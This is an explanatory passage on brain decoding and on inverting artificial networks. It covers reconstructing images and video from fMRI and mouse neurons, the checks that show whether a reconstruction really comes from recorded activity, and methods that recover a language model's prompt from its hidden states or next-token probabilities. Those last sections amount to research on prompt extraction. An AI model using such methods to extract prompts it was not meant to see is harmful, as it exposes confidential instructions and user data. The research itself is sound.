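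In *The Pictorial Cortex*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of decoding scans from people who contributed no training data. They combined four datasets covering 219 people and 816,660 scan-image pairs, and held out 13 people for testing. Their system first compresses each scan with a network trained on resting-state scans from more than 40,000 other people. It then splits the result into a part that depends on the picture and a remainder, taking into account who was scanned and in which experiment. During training, the system swaps the picture parts of two scans made while people viewed the same image, then has to rebuild both scans. It can do this well only if the picture part contains what the two scans have in common. A ready-made diffusion model turns the picture part into an image.

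| Dataset | People held out | Pixel correlation | AlexNet comparison | CLIP comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 1 | 0.158 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| HCP-Movie | 10 | 0.133 | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 1 | 0.083 | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 1 | 0.044 | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| Average of the four | | 0.104 | 71.5% | 71.2% |

The percentages come from two-way comparisons like those of Shen and colleagues, but using features instead of pixels. Chance is again 50 percent. The AlexNet features come from an early layer of an image-recognition network and reflect local appearance, while the CLIP features mostly reflect content. MindEye2, a leading 2024 decoder that Huo and colleagues retrained on the same data, averaged 58.2 percent on the AlexNet comparison and 56.5 percent on CLIP, but its pixel correlation of 0.095 was almost as high as that of their own method.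 The new method is much better at conveying roughly what a new person saw, but it still recovers very little of the exact image. Its results improved most as the training set grew from 10 to 25 people, and the gains leveled off as the number approached 200.

Video is harder to reconstruct because blood oxygenation changes slowly. *Neurons++* (October 2026) reports the best results so far on standard tests of video reconstruction from fMRI. Its decoder estimates the main object's outline, then the kinds of object present, then a sentence describing the scene, and finally a blurry clip, with each step building on the earlier ones. A ready-made video generator uses these estimates to produce the final clip. The system first trains on eight people's responses to still images, which provide cleaner examples of objects and layouts, and then adapts to one person's responses to video. Each measured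 response covers six frames, so the generator must supply any motion that the response does not determine.

Zhang and colleagues tried to change one aspect of a reconstruction while leaving the rest alone. To edit in "winter", for example, they used CLIP to find the 100 training photographs that best matched the word, averaged the scans that those photographs had evoked, and set the weakest three quarters of the voxels to zero. They then added the resulting pattern *x*<sub>c</sub> to a new scan *x*:

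*x*′ = (*x* + α*x*<sub>c</sub>) × ‖*x*‖ / ‖*x* + α*x*<sub>c</sub>‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and the last factor keeps the overall size of the scan unchanged. Four existing decoders, including Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2, reconstructed images from the edited scans without retraining. As α increased, all four turned a water-sports scene into a snowy one and largely kept the person's pose.

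Editing only the decoded CLIP image features generally preserved the picture better than editing the whole scan. Even so, with the decoder MindEye, a stronger edit lowered the picture's similarity to the unedited reconstruction from 64.3 to 57.9 percent while raising its similarity to the target concept from 24.0 to 24.8 percent.

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the scans contain separable information about different aspects of a scene. The averaged scans clearly contain information about the concept, since the decoders produced recognizable pictures from them alone. The clean combination is weaker evidence because Brain-Diffuser's translator is linear. Apart from the rescaling, adding *x*<sub>c</sub> shifts the decoded features by the same amount whatever the original scan was, and the generator then produces a plausible picture that fits the sum. In a test on imagined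 pictures, editing raised the average match to the intended concept from 21.1 to 25.4 percent. Applying the same edit to an average training scan gave 24.2 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on what the person was imagining.

### Reconstructions from recorded neurons

Recordings from individual neurons avoid the blurring of fMRI, and decoders for them can rely less on ready-made generators. In *MEIcoder*, Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík (2025) reconstruct images from activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. For each neuron, they compute a *most exciting input*, the image that a model predicts will make the neuron respond most strongly. Adding up these images, each weighted by its neuron's response, gives a crude reconstruction, much as a population vector adds up preferred directions. Because V1 neurons do not respond linearly, they replace the sum with a small network and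 train it to produce accurate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

On one dataset, with 8,587 neurons from a single mouse, Sobotka and colleagues trained the decoder on 4,500 grayscale photographs and tested it on 100 others. They ran MindEye2, which was designed for fMRI, on the same recordings.

| Decoder | Structural similarity | Pixel correlation | AlexNet comparison, early layer | AlexNet comparison, later layer |
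|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEIcoder | 0.400 | 0.679 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| MindEye2 | 0.277 | 0.560 | 94.6% | 87.8% |

*Structural similarity* compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical images score 1. In a second mouse, a simpler network had a higher pixel correlation than MEIcoder (0.539 against 0.503), but MEIcoder did much better on the feature comparisons. Removing the most exciting inputs reduced performance more than removing any other component the researchers tested. About 1,000 to 2,500 neurons were enough to reconstruct recognizable handwritten digits.

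In *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026) reconstructed ten-second movies by inverting an encoder. They trained a network to predict the activity of about 8,000 V1 neurons from a movie and from the mouse's running speed, pupil size and pupil position. To decode a recording, they started with a blank gray movie and adjusted its pixels until the predicted activity matched the recorded activity. Shen and colleagues used the same kind of search, but matched the activity of VGG19's units. Matching the neurons' activity directly removes the need for a separate model that translates brain activity into unit activity.

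Across 50 reconstructions from five mice, the correlation with the true movies was 0.57. Each reconstruction used a single viewing of the movie, and the score included only the part of the screen that the recorded neurons covered. An earlier study of still images in awake mice reached 0.24, though Bauer and colleagues caution that the two tasks are not directly comparable. Averaging the movies from seven separately trained encoders improved the correlation by 28 percent, probably by canceling noise. Discarding half of the neurons reduced the correlation by only about 10 percent.

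The encoder's predictions matched the recorded activity more closely for the reconstructed movie than for the movie the mouse had watched. The search optimizes this match, but a closer match does not always mean a more accurate picture. The search can add patterns to the pixels to fit noise in the neurons or influences missing from the encoder.

### Why a stronger prior makes the picture harder to interpret

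In the mouse experiment, MindEye2 sometimes produced sharp pictures of things that were not in the original images, including a woman's face and a giraffe. Its ready-made generator has a strong prior for images with recognizable subjects, so it produces a subject even when the neural activity leaves the subject unclear. MEIcoder also has a prior, but much of it concerns what excites the recorded neurons, and MEIcoder's errors are less dramatic.

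The two versions of Shen and colleagues' method show a smaller difference of the same kind. Adding the image-generating network made the pictures slightly more convincing to people but slightly less accurate pixel by pixel. Because appearance alone cannot show which details came from neural activity, Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing the reconstruction with the stimulus and considering how many different outputs the prior allows.

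A strong prior that limits the number of possible outputs lets a decoder get many details right from little information. Suppose a decoder can return only one of 1,000 stored photographs. Ten bits are enough to choose the right one, and all 150,528 of its pixel values will be correct. Ten bits would determine only ten of the hundred patches in the random grids that Miyawaki and colleagues used, because each patch was independent of the others.

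Comparing the output with the stimulus only partly separates what came from the scan from what the generator added. Suppose a scan reveals only that the person saw a giraffe, and the generator adds dry grass and a thorn tree because most photographs of giraffes contain them. If the test photograph was taken on the savannah, these details will be correct and raise the score, even though nothing in the scan distinguished dry grass from a zoo's concrete floor.

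Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who communicates through a brain implant may want the most probable picture, and a good prior improves that guess. For finding out what a brain area encodes, Kriegeskorte and Douglas doubt that the most natural-looking picture is the right goal. But removing the prior would not make the decoder neutral, because it would then treat every pattern of pixels as equally likely and ignore which stimuli the visual system evolved to handle. They expect visual areas to be specialized for natural scenes, and in 2019 they noted that nobody had shown that V1 activity allows precise reconstruction of arbitrary images.

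Researchers can keep the prior and choose test pictures that violate it. A picture of a giraffe in a zoo is more informative than one of a giraffe on the savannah, because the generator's usual background for a giraffe would be wrong. The letters and colored shapes that Shen and colleagues used serve the same purpose, since decoders fitted to photographs of objects are unlikely to produce them by default.

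## Checking that the reconstruction comes from the recorded activity

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two diffusion-based decoders, Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's method. Both had produced realistic reconstructions of photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 fMRI scans from each of eight people.

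### Moving the decoders to unfamiliar pictures

The researchers refitted both decoders to the scans that Shen and colleagues had collected. The test photographs in that dataset come from new categories, and another 40 test images are artificial. Both decoders need captions for training, so the researchers had online workers write five for each training photograph.

The decoders still produced realistic pictures, but they resembled the originals much less than before. Even for simple geometric shapes, the pictures looked little like the shape. The older method of Shen and colleagues, which has no diffusion model, captured the main structures in both datasets.

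This comparison has some weaknesses. The second dataset has only about 8,000 scans per person, so some of the decline may come from having less data. The comparison used one person from each dataset, and two of the researchers had helped develop the older method. But the researchers also found a more specific explanation in the pictures.

Shirakawa and colleagues took the CLIP features of the captions in the Natural Scenes Dataset and plotted them on a map that places similar captions close together. The map showed about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" described the pictures in each. The test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures, and many had close matches in the training set, with similar objects in a similar layout. A decoder could therefore do well by identifying the cluster and using the generator to produce a typical picture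 from it. Shirakawa and colleagues call this a blend of classification and hallucination, and they argue that it explains much of the apparent success.

The same problem can arise with other stimuli. A study that reconstructed music from fMRI used 540 pieces from ten genres, and the training and test pieces came from the same genres. In a movie dataset that other researchers have reused, many test frames were nearly identical to training frames.

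### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

A more direct test is to remove the information from the activity and see whether the output still looks right. Shirakawa and colleagues independently shuffled each voxel's values across the pictures in the test scans. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the scans no longer contained any information about which picture the person had seen.

The researchers then selected results as Takagi and Nishimoto had, generating five images for each test picture and keeping the one most similar to the original. They still obtained convincing reconstructions.

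The selection step uses the correct answer, so it can make a decoder look accurate when it is not. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a formula for this effect. If a single attempt has a probability γ of looking convincing by chance, the probability that at least one of *m* independent attempts does so is

1 − (1 − γ)<sup>*m*</sup>

With γ = 0.2 and five attempts, this comes to 67 percent. Five images generated from the same scan are not fully independent, so the real increase is smaller.

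Shirakawa and colleagues showed examples from the shuffled scans but did not report how often such examples occurred. The experiment shows that pictures selected in this way are poor evidence, but it does not measure how much the decoder normally relies on the scans. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select Brain-Diffuser's images this way, and a later report in this line of work chose images at random.

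Shuffling every voxel separately also destroys the normal relationships between voxels, so the decoder receives input unlike any real scan. Shuffling whole scans avoids this by giving the decoder a real scan of the wrong picture. *AVID* (2026), a dataset for decoding visual imagery prompted by sounds, includes this control, using 50 shuffled versions of each participant's data with the same trained decoder and scoring. Some tests also use random numbers with the same average and spread as the real signals. Scores on these inputs provide a measured chance level, which can be higher than the theoretical one.

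Kamitani and Shirakawa explain why this measurement matters. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when the claim is true than when it is false:

Λ = P(convincing | faithful) / P(convincing | not faithful)

Suppose that 95 percent of faithful reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90 percent of unfaithful ones. Then Λ is about 1.06, and realism is very weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose instead that the test is to pick the true stimulus out of 100 candidates, and that faithful reconstructions pass 90 percent of the time and unfaithful ones 1 percent. Then Λ is 90. For a real decoder, researchers can use shuffled scans to estimate how often unfaithful reconstructions pass. The estimate is fair only if the shuffled data go through the whole procedure, including any selection of the best images.

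A decoder can pass this test by recognizing only the category, because shuffled scans would usually give it the wrong one. A test in *Neurons++* has the same limitation. The researchers suppressed or amplified signals from particular brain regions and observed how the decoded content changed. Such changes show that the output depends on the scan, but not how much of its detail comes from the scan.

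### Testing the generator and the translator separately

A researcher can test the generator alone by giving it a picture's true features instead of the decoded ones. Shirakawa and colleagues call this a *recovery check*. If the generator cannot reproduce the picture from its true features, even a perfect translator could not have reconstructed it. With true features, both diffusion-based methods produced images that had the right content but did not closely resemble the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, the autoencoder features alone were enough to recover a picture closely, but the images generated from CLIP features differed considerably from it. The stage that makes Brain-Diffuser's pictures realistic can therefore also make them less accurate.

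To test the translator, the researchers compared the features decoded from each test scan with the true features of the test picture and all 8,859 training pictures, and counted how often the test picture was the best match. The success rate was close to zero for Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features. The VGG19 features used by the older method did moderately well in some middle layers.

This test is demanding because the training set contains pictures very similar to many of the test pictures. A rate near zero means that the decoded features were almost always closer to those of some training picture than to those of the picture the person was viewing. The decoded features could still have contained some information.

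### Output dimension collapse

Part of the reason lies in the mathematics of ridge regression. To predict all the features at once, the decoder uses the same formula as before, with **R** again the table of recorded activity. A table **Y**, with one row of features per training picture, replaces the list **s**:

**W** = (**R**<sup>T</sup>**R** + λ**I**)<sup>−1</sup> **R**<sup>T</sup>**Y**

For a new scan **r**, the predicted features are

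**ŷ** = **W**<sup>T</sup>**r** = **Y**<sup>T</sup>**m**, where **m** = **R**(**R**<sup>T</sup>**R** + λ**I**)<sup>−1</sup>**r**

Written out, this is

**ŷ** = *m*<sub>1</sub>**y**<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>**y**<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>**y**<sub>N</sub>

where **y**<sub>i</sub> is the list of features of the *i*-th training picture. The prediction is always a weighted sum of the training pictures' features. The new scan determines the amounts *m*<sub>i</sub>, but nothing in it can take the prediction outside the space that those features span. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction *output dimension collapse*.

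Suppose three numbers describe how much animal, vehicle and grass a picture contains. Every training picture shows either an animal on grass, (1, 0, 1), or a car on a road, (0, 1, 0). Any weighted sum of these has the form (*a*, *b*, *a*), so a decoder that predicts such sums always predicts equal amounts of animal and grass. If a person looks at a car parked on grass, (0, 1, 1), the closest possible prediction is (0.5, 1, 0.5), a car with half an animal and half the grass. This is true even if the scan measures both animal and grass perfectly. A generator that receives these features may then draw an animal that wasn't in the picture.

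The restriction does no harm if the training pictures vary in enough independent ways. For example, weighted sums of the 440 random grids that Miyawaki and colleagues used can produce any pattern of a hundred patches, including letters.

Shirakawa and colleagues used a simulation to test how varied a decoder's training data must be. They generated artificial features in clusters, converted them into noisy "brain activity", and fitted a ridge decoder to 500,000 examples. They then tested the decoder on a cluster left out of training. When there were few training clusters, the decoder never identified the new one. With enough training clusters, it did as well on new clusters as on those used in training, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

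The number of clusters needed to identify new clusters more than half the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging, because the number needed to give every new picture a close neighbor in the feature space would grow exponentially. The decoder only needs examples that vary along every dimension, which it can then combine.

Output dimension collapse can also happen without clusters, because *N* training pictures span at most *N* dimensions and latent features often have far more. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured the effect on the data of Shen and colleagues, where 1,200 training pictures have to cover about a million feature dimensions. They replaced the original sparse decoders with ridge regression. For each test picture, they then calculated the weighted sum of training features closest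 to the true features, which is the best possible prediction and requires no brain data. The squared error that remained, which better scans could not have removed, was 70 percent of the scan-based prediction's error for photographs and 40 percent for artificial images.

Sparse decoders avoid this limit because they can use different voxels for different features. Each feature then has its own set of amounts *m*<sub>i</sub>, so the decoder could raise the grass without raising the animal. But Otsuka and colleagues found that sparse decoders predicted VGG19 features only slightly better than ridge regression did, and CLIP features no better. Their analysis suggests that noise in current fMRI data causes much of the remaining error.

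### Removing a whole kind of content from training

The derivation applies to linear translators that use the same voxels for every feature. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that nonlinear translators have a similar or perhaps worse problem, because they can fit the training examples more closely. A researcher can check for this problem by removing one kind of stimulus from the training data and testing the decoder on it.

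Shirakawa and colleagues first did this with Brain-Diffuser's linear translator. They divided the Natural Scenes Dataset into 40 clusters and, for example, removed all the skiing pictures from the training set before decoding scans of people looking at skiing. As a control, they fitted the translator to an equal number of pictures that could include skiing. They checked which cluster's average features were closest to the decoded ones. When the relevant cluster was left out of training, the translator's accuracy was often zero, below the 2.5 percent expected from guessing. The decoded features moved toward clusters that were in the training set.

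Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, extended the test to newer, nonlinear decoders. For each of four people, they removed each of 12 broad kinds of content in turn, such as animals, vehicles or food, from that person's training data. They then used an object detector to check whether the reconstructions contained the right object, for example a zebra if the person had seen one.

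| Decoder | Right object, kind included in training | Right object, kind removed | CLIP comparison, kind included | CLIP comparison, kind removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% |

MindEye2 and Brain-IT, a 2026 decoder, also learn from other people's scans, which still included the removed kind. Both declined anyway, though Brain-IT declined much less than the others.

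Removing one kind of content also shrinks the training set, so Kim and colleagues ran a control with a version of MindEye2 fitted to one person. With all 9,000 training pictures, 46.2 percent of its reconstructions of animal pictures contained the right animal. This fell only to 45.6 percent when they removed 1,934 pictures without animals, but to 1.5 percent when they removed the 1,934 pictures with animals.

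The real scans must have contained information about the animals that the decoder had not learned to use. Kim and colleagues also fitted an encoder and used it to make artificial scans for the removed pictures. When they added these to the training data, MindEye2's success on real scans rose from 9.6 to 28.8 percent. In a version of MindEye2 fitted to one person at a time, an encoder fitted without anyone's responses to the removed kind of picture still recovered 41 percent of the loss. It could do this because it described pictures with the features of a ready-made image network, which had already been trained on pictures that included animals.

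Extra data alone does not explain the improvement. For one person, pairing the removed pictures with their matching artificial scans recovered 64 percent of the loss. Adding the same number of artificial scans for pictures without the removed content recovered 2 percent. Pairing the removed pictures with artificial scans for other content recovered 12 percent.

### Why pairwise scores stay high

In the table above, removing a kind of content had a much smaller effect on the CLIP comparison than on the object test. In the one-person control, the CLIP score was still 71.8 percent when almost none of the reconstructions contained the right animal. In Shirakawa and colleagues' experiment, two-way comparisons also often stayed above chance even when the translator never identified the cluster.

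Researchers call such two-way comparisons *pairwise identification*. The alternative picture is usually easy to rule out. If the person saw a zebra and the decoder returned an empty field, the field would still be closer to the zebra picture than to one of a kitchen.

Shirakawa and colleagues calculated how high the score can get when a decoder recovers only the category. Suppose that a large test set is divided equally among *k* categories. The alternative comes from the same category as the true picture with probability 1/*k*, and the decoder then has to guess. Otherwise it chooses correctly with probability *q*. The expected accuracy is

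Acc = 0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*q*

If there are two categories and the decoder always tells them apart (*k* = 2 and *q* = 1), its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5, or 75 percent, although it cannot distinguish any two pictures within a category. With 40 categories, its accuracy would be 98.75 percent. The clusters in the Natural Scenes Dataset are not equally large or perfectly separable, but a decoder could clearly score above 90 percent on that dataset by decoding little more than the cluster.

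The choice of features can also inflate the score. If a method creates a picture to match decoded CLIP features, comparing pictures by their CLIP features partly checks whether the method did what it was built to do. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) describes a case in which this comparison gave a score of about 75 percent for reconstructions that differed substantially from the targets. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of methods for reconstructing mental imagery, a picture of a typical member of the right category can get a good CLIP score even if it has no other connection to the scan.

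Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend choosing alternatives from the same category and matching them on simple properties such as brightness. This also helps with the giraffe on the savannah. If the alternatives are other giraffes, some of them on concrete, the generator's usual background no longer helps identify the correct image, so the information that distinguishes it has to come from the scan.

### What each level of generalization supports

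Each kind of test data supports a different conclusion.

| Test stimuli | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of the training stimuli | The activity distinguishes these particular stimuli | Whether the decoder works on any others |
| New stimuli of the same kinds | The decoder uses something that stimuli of a kind have in common | Whether it recovers more than the kind |
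| New kinds of stimuli | The decoder can combine features in ways absent from its training data | Which features it uses, and how far this extends |

Using more pictures does not by itself move a test to a higher level. A weighted sum of retinal signals can't provide a general way to tell cats from dogs. But as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, a linear decoder has so many weights that it can learn the right answer for each photograph in a large set, and it will then succeed on new recordings of the same photographs. The failure shows only when the decoder is tested on different cats and dogs.

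Suppose a decoder for a later visual area does work on different cats and dogs. It might be using the shape of the ears or eyes, or some other feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest finding out which by testing the decoder on artificial images that contain only some of these features.

The usual train-test split of the Natural Scenes Dataset tests decoders on new pictures of the same kinds as those in the training data. Success is meaningful, since the decoder must extract something from the scan to get the content right, but it is not zero-shot prediction.

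The ready-made parts of the decoder, such as CLIP and diffusion models, are trained on images from the internet, which probably include the public photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. A picture left out of the translator's training may therefore still have been in the generator's training data. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest testing with pictures that have never been online, such as ones the researchers make themselves.

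### The checks in order

It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least work. The first three need no brain data, so researchers can run them before they scan anyone.

1. Find the closest training pictures for every test picture. If they share both content and layout, change the division between training and test data.
2. Give the generator the true features of the test pictures. If it does not return the pictures, choose different features or a different generator.
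3. For a translator that uses the same voxels for every feature, calculate the best weighted sum of training features for each test picture. If this is already far from the true features, the training pictures are too few or too similar.
4. Before seeing any results, decide how many images to generate, which ones to show and how to score them. If several images come from each scan, score them all or choose at random.
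5. Repeat the whole procedure with the scans shuffled across pictures, and report the score next to the real one. If the two are similar, the apparent success did not come from the activity.
6. Test whether each reconstruction identifies the true picture among many others from the same category. Measure similarity with features that played no part in making the reconstruction.
7. Remove whole kinds of content from the training data and test on them, with a control that removes the same number of other pictures. Then test on artificial images. If the decoder does well on familiar kinds and fails on new ones, report it as a decoder of those kinds, however detailed its pictures look.

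## Recovering the input of an artificial network from its activations

Researchers can extend the recovery check to study an artificial network for its own sake. Because the network itself is a perfect encoder, they can test any candidate input by running it through the network. In *feature inversion*, they search for an input that produces the activations found at a given layer.

### Inverting an image-recognition network

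Researchers have inverted small networks since the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, first did this with modern deep networks for image recognition. Writing *y* for the given activations and *f*(*v*) for the activations that image *v* causes, they looked for the image that minimizes

‖*f*(*v*) − *y*‖² / ‖*y*‖² + λ*R*(*v*)

The first term measures the mismatch in activations. The second, *R*(*v*), is a prior in the form of a penalty that is large when neighboring pixels differ sharply or when brightness is outside the normal range. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels to reduce the total, as Shen and colleagues later did with activations decoded from brain scans.

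Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from the output of each of the 20 processing steps in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The first few steps gave almost exact copies of the photograph, and the middle ones gave faithful but increasingly blurred copies. Near the end, the reconstructions were arrangements of parts similar, but not identical, to those in the original. For a picture of a flamingo, they showed several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes.

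The images found by inversion produce nearly the same activations as the original, so the last steps of the network process them in nearly the same way. Inversion therefore shows what information a layer discards as well as what it keeps, provided that the researcher runs the search several times and compares the results.

The final step outputs one number per category. A follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), found that these numbers preserve some details of the particular picture as well as its category. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct the picture, and it recovered colors and rough outlines from the category probabilities alone. This is possible because two pictures of a fox can get the same top category and still differ in the small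 probabilities for the other 999. But a network trained on photographs also learns which colors and outlines are common, so its prior may have supplied some of those in the reconstructions.

A close match in activations does not guarantee an accurate picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. In the last layer, it averaged 8.5 percent with their preferred prior and 5.3 percent with a prior a hundred times weaker. But when they weakened the prior considerably, the images barely resembled anything natural. Evidently, many inputs that look like noise to a person have almost the same activations as a picture of a flamingo, and only the prior stops the search from returning them.

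The prior also affects how deep a layer can be before inversion appears to fail. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted single layers of VGG19, the 19-layer network that Shen and colleagues used, for three sample images. Adjusting the pixels with no prior recovered the images reasonably well up to about layer 11. A weak prior, an untrained image-generating network whose structure favors image-like patterns, extended this to layer 13. With a generator trained on natural images, recovery worked up to layer 15.

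The result without a prior is the clearest evidence that the activations themselves retain fine detail. Success at layer 15 shows only that the activations contain enough information to pick out roughly the right image from those the trained generator can make. The exact layer limits are also a matter of judgment, since Kamitani and colleagues gave a higher one for an untrained generator. *Readout Representation* (2025) extends this kind of test to 64 images, all 16 of VGG19's convolutional layers, and deliberately perturbed features.

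### Why different prompts leave different states

Text allows a stricter test because a reconstruction can be checked word for word against the original. A language model such as GPT-2 splits its input, the *prompt*, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. Each layer in a stack then updates the list at every position, using *attention* to bring in information from earlier positions. The list at one position after a given layer is a *state*. The model predicts the next token from the final state at the last position. Engineers call this design a decoder-only transformer, but this use of "decoder" is unrelated to an observer's decoder.

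Several of these operations discard information when considered alone. One of them rescales each list to a standard size, for example, so two lists that differ only in scale come out the same. It was therefore natural to suppose that different prompts could end in the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If *s* and *s*′ are different prompts and **r**(*s*; θ) is the last-token state of a model with weights θ, then with probability one

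**r**(*s*; θ) ≠ **r**(*s*′; θ)

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between zero and one. Every component of the model must be *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness in which a power series exactly equals the function near each point.

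1. Take two different prompts and let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states. The function *h* is real-analytic, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random draw from a bell curve has no chance of landing exactly on either.
2. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find a single setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, one can choose weights that make the last state depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, one can make the attention mechanism copy the first mismatched token into the last state. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them at once.
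3. A training step replaces θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the training loss and η the step size. This map can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but except on a set with no volume it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still have no chance of landing where two prompts collide, however many steps the training takes.

A designer can deliberately make the theorem fail, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Real computers also violate its assumptions because they round numbers. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, contains 4,096 numbers. At 32 bits each, they can take at most 2<sup>131,072</sup> different values. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries roughly 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 8,000 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must share a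 state. This argument doesn't show how to find such a pair or whether anyone would ever come across one.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs formed from 100,000 prompts, which came from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs for each of two models, and again they found no collisions.

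### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

To find the only prompt that fits, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues call SIPIT uses the fact that each state depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the hidden prompt is "dogs chase cats". Someone who has the model and the three states from one of its layers can recover the prompt as follows.

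1. Run the model on "cats", on "chase" and on "dogs", and compare each result with the first state. Only "dogs" matches.
2. Run it on "dogs cats", "dogs chase" and "dogs dogs", and compare the last state of each with the second state. Only "dogs chase" matches.
3. Try the three possible continuations of "dogs chase" in the same way. Only "cats" reproduces the third state.

This takes at most nine trials, although there are 27 possible three-word prompts. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, while there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts. SIPIT saves further time by calculating which tokens are likely to bring the state closer to the target and trying those first.

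Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, using the smallest version of GPT-2. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. The output of brain decoders often comes partly from a prior that favors plausible stimuli. SIPIT has no such prior, and ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the information must have come from the states.

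SIPIT needs the states at every position. In principle the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to use it to future work. The states must also contain fairly little noise. SIPIT is guaranteed to work if the noise in each state is less than half the smallest gap between the states that different next tokens would produce. For example, suppose each state were a single number and three candidate tokens would give 2.0, 5.0 and 5.4. If the true value is 5.0 and noise changes it to 5.1, the nearest candidate is still the right one. If noise changes it to 5.3, the nearest candidate is 5.4, which is wrong. The smallest gap is 0.4, so noise below 0.2 cannot cause an error.

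A different search on the same model shows how a decoder can fail even when all the information is present. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a program that adjusts a token's embedding continuously, as if there were tokens between the real ones, and chooses a real token only at the end. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. Raising the limits to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates increased this to 97.5 percent. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbors. In a comparison on 100 of the prompts, SIPIT, which checks real tokens throughout the search, recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

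Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect errors without the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting states with the given ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times larger for prompts recovered with an error than for those recovered correctly. Someone decoding a brain cannot check an answer this way, because no model of a brain predicts its activity nearly as exactly.

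### Recovering a prompt from the model's outputs

An outsider who cannot read a model's states may still be able to see the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. These reveal a great deal about the final state. If **h** is that state, **w**<sub>i</sub> is the list of weights for token *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the token's probability, then

log *p*<sub>i</sub> − log *p*<sub>j</sub> = (**w**<sub>i</sub> − **w**<sub>j</sub>) · **h**

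Each pair of probabilities thus gives one weighted sum of the numbers in **h**. An observer who knows the weights can solve for **h** once there are as many independent sums as numbers in it. Without the weights, the observer still gets the same information, but knows **h** only up to a linear transformation.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this fact to compress the probabilities. They then trained a separate language model on two million example instructions to turn the compressed probabilities into prompts. Given the probabilities for only the first token of the response, this model exactly recovered 24.3 percent of new prompts to Llama 2 Chat. With the probabilities for the first 64 tokens, it recovered 51.1 percent. Nazir and colleagues suggest that some parts of a prompt do not affect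 the output until later in the response.

By the theorem, the first set of probabilities should nearly always be enough to identify the prompt, since it normally determines the final state. The low success rate therefore reflects how much the trained decoder can extract. The decoder also learns from training which prompts are likely, and its results depend on the kind of text. It recovered 60.5 percent of requests for computer code exactly, but only 13.0 percent of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. It also did worse on a newer model, recovering 32.6 percent of the ordinary instructions to Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45.4 percent of those to Llama 2 under the same settings.

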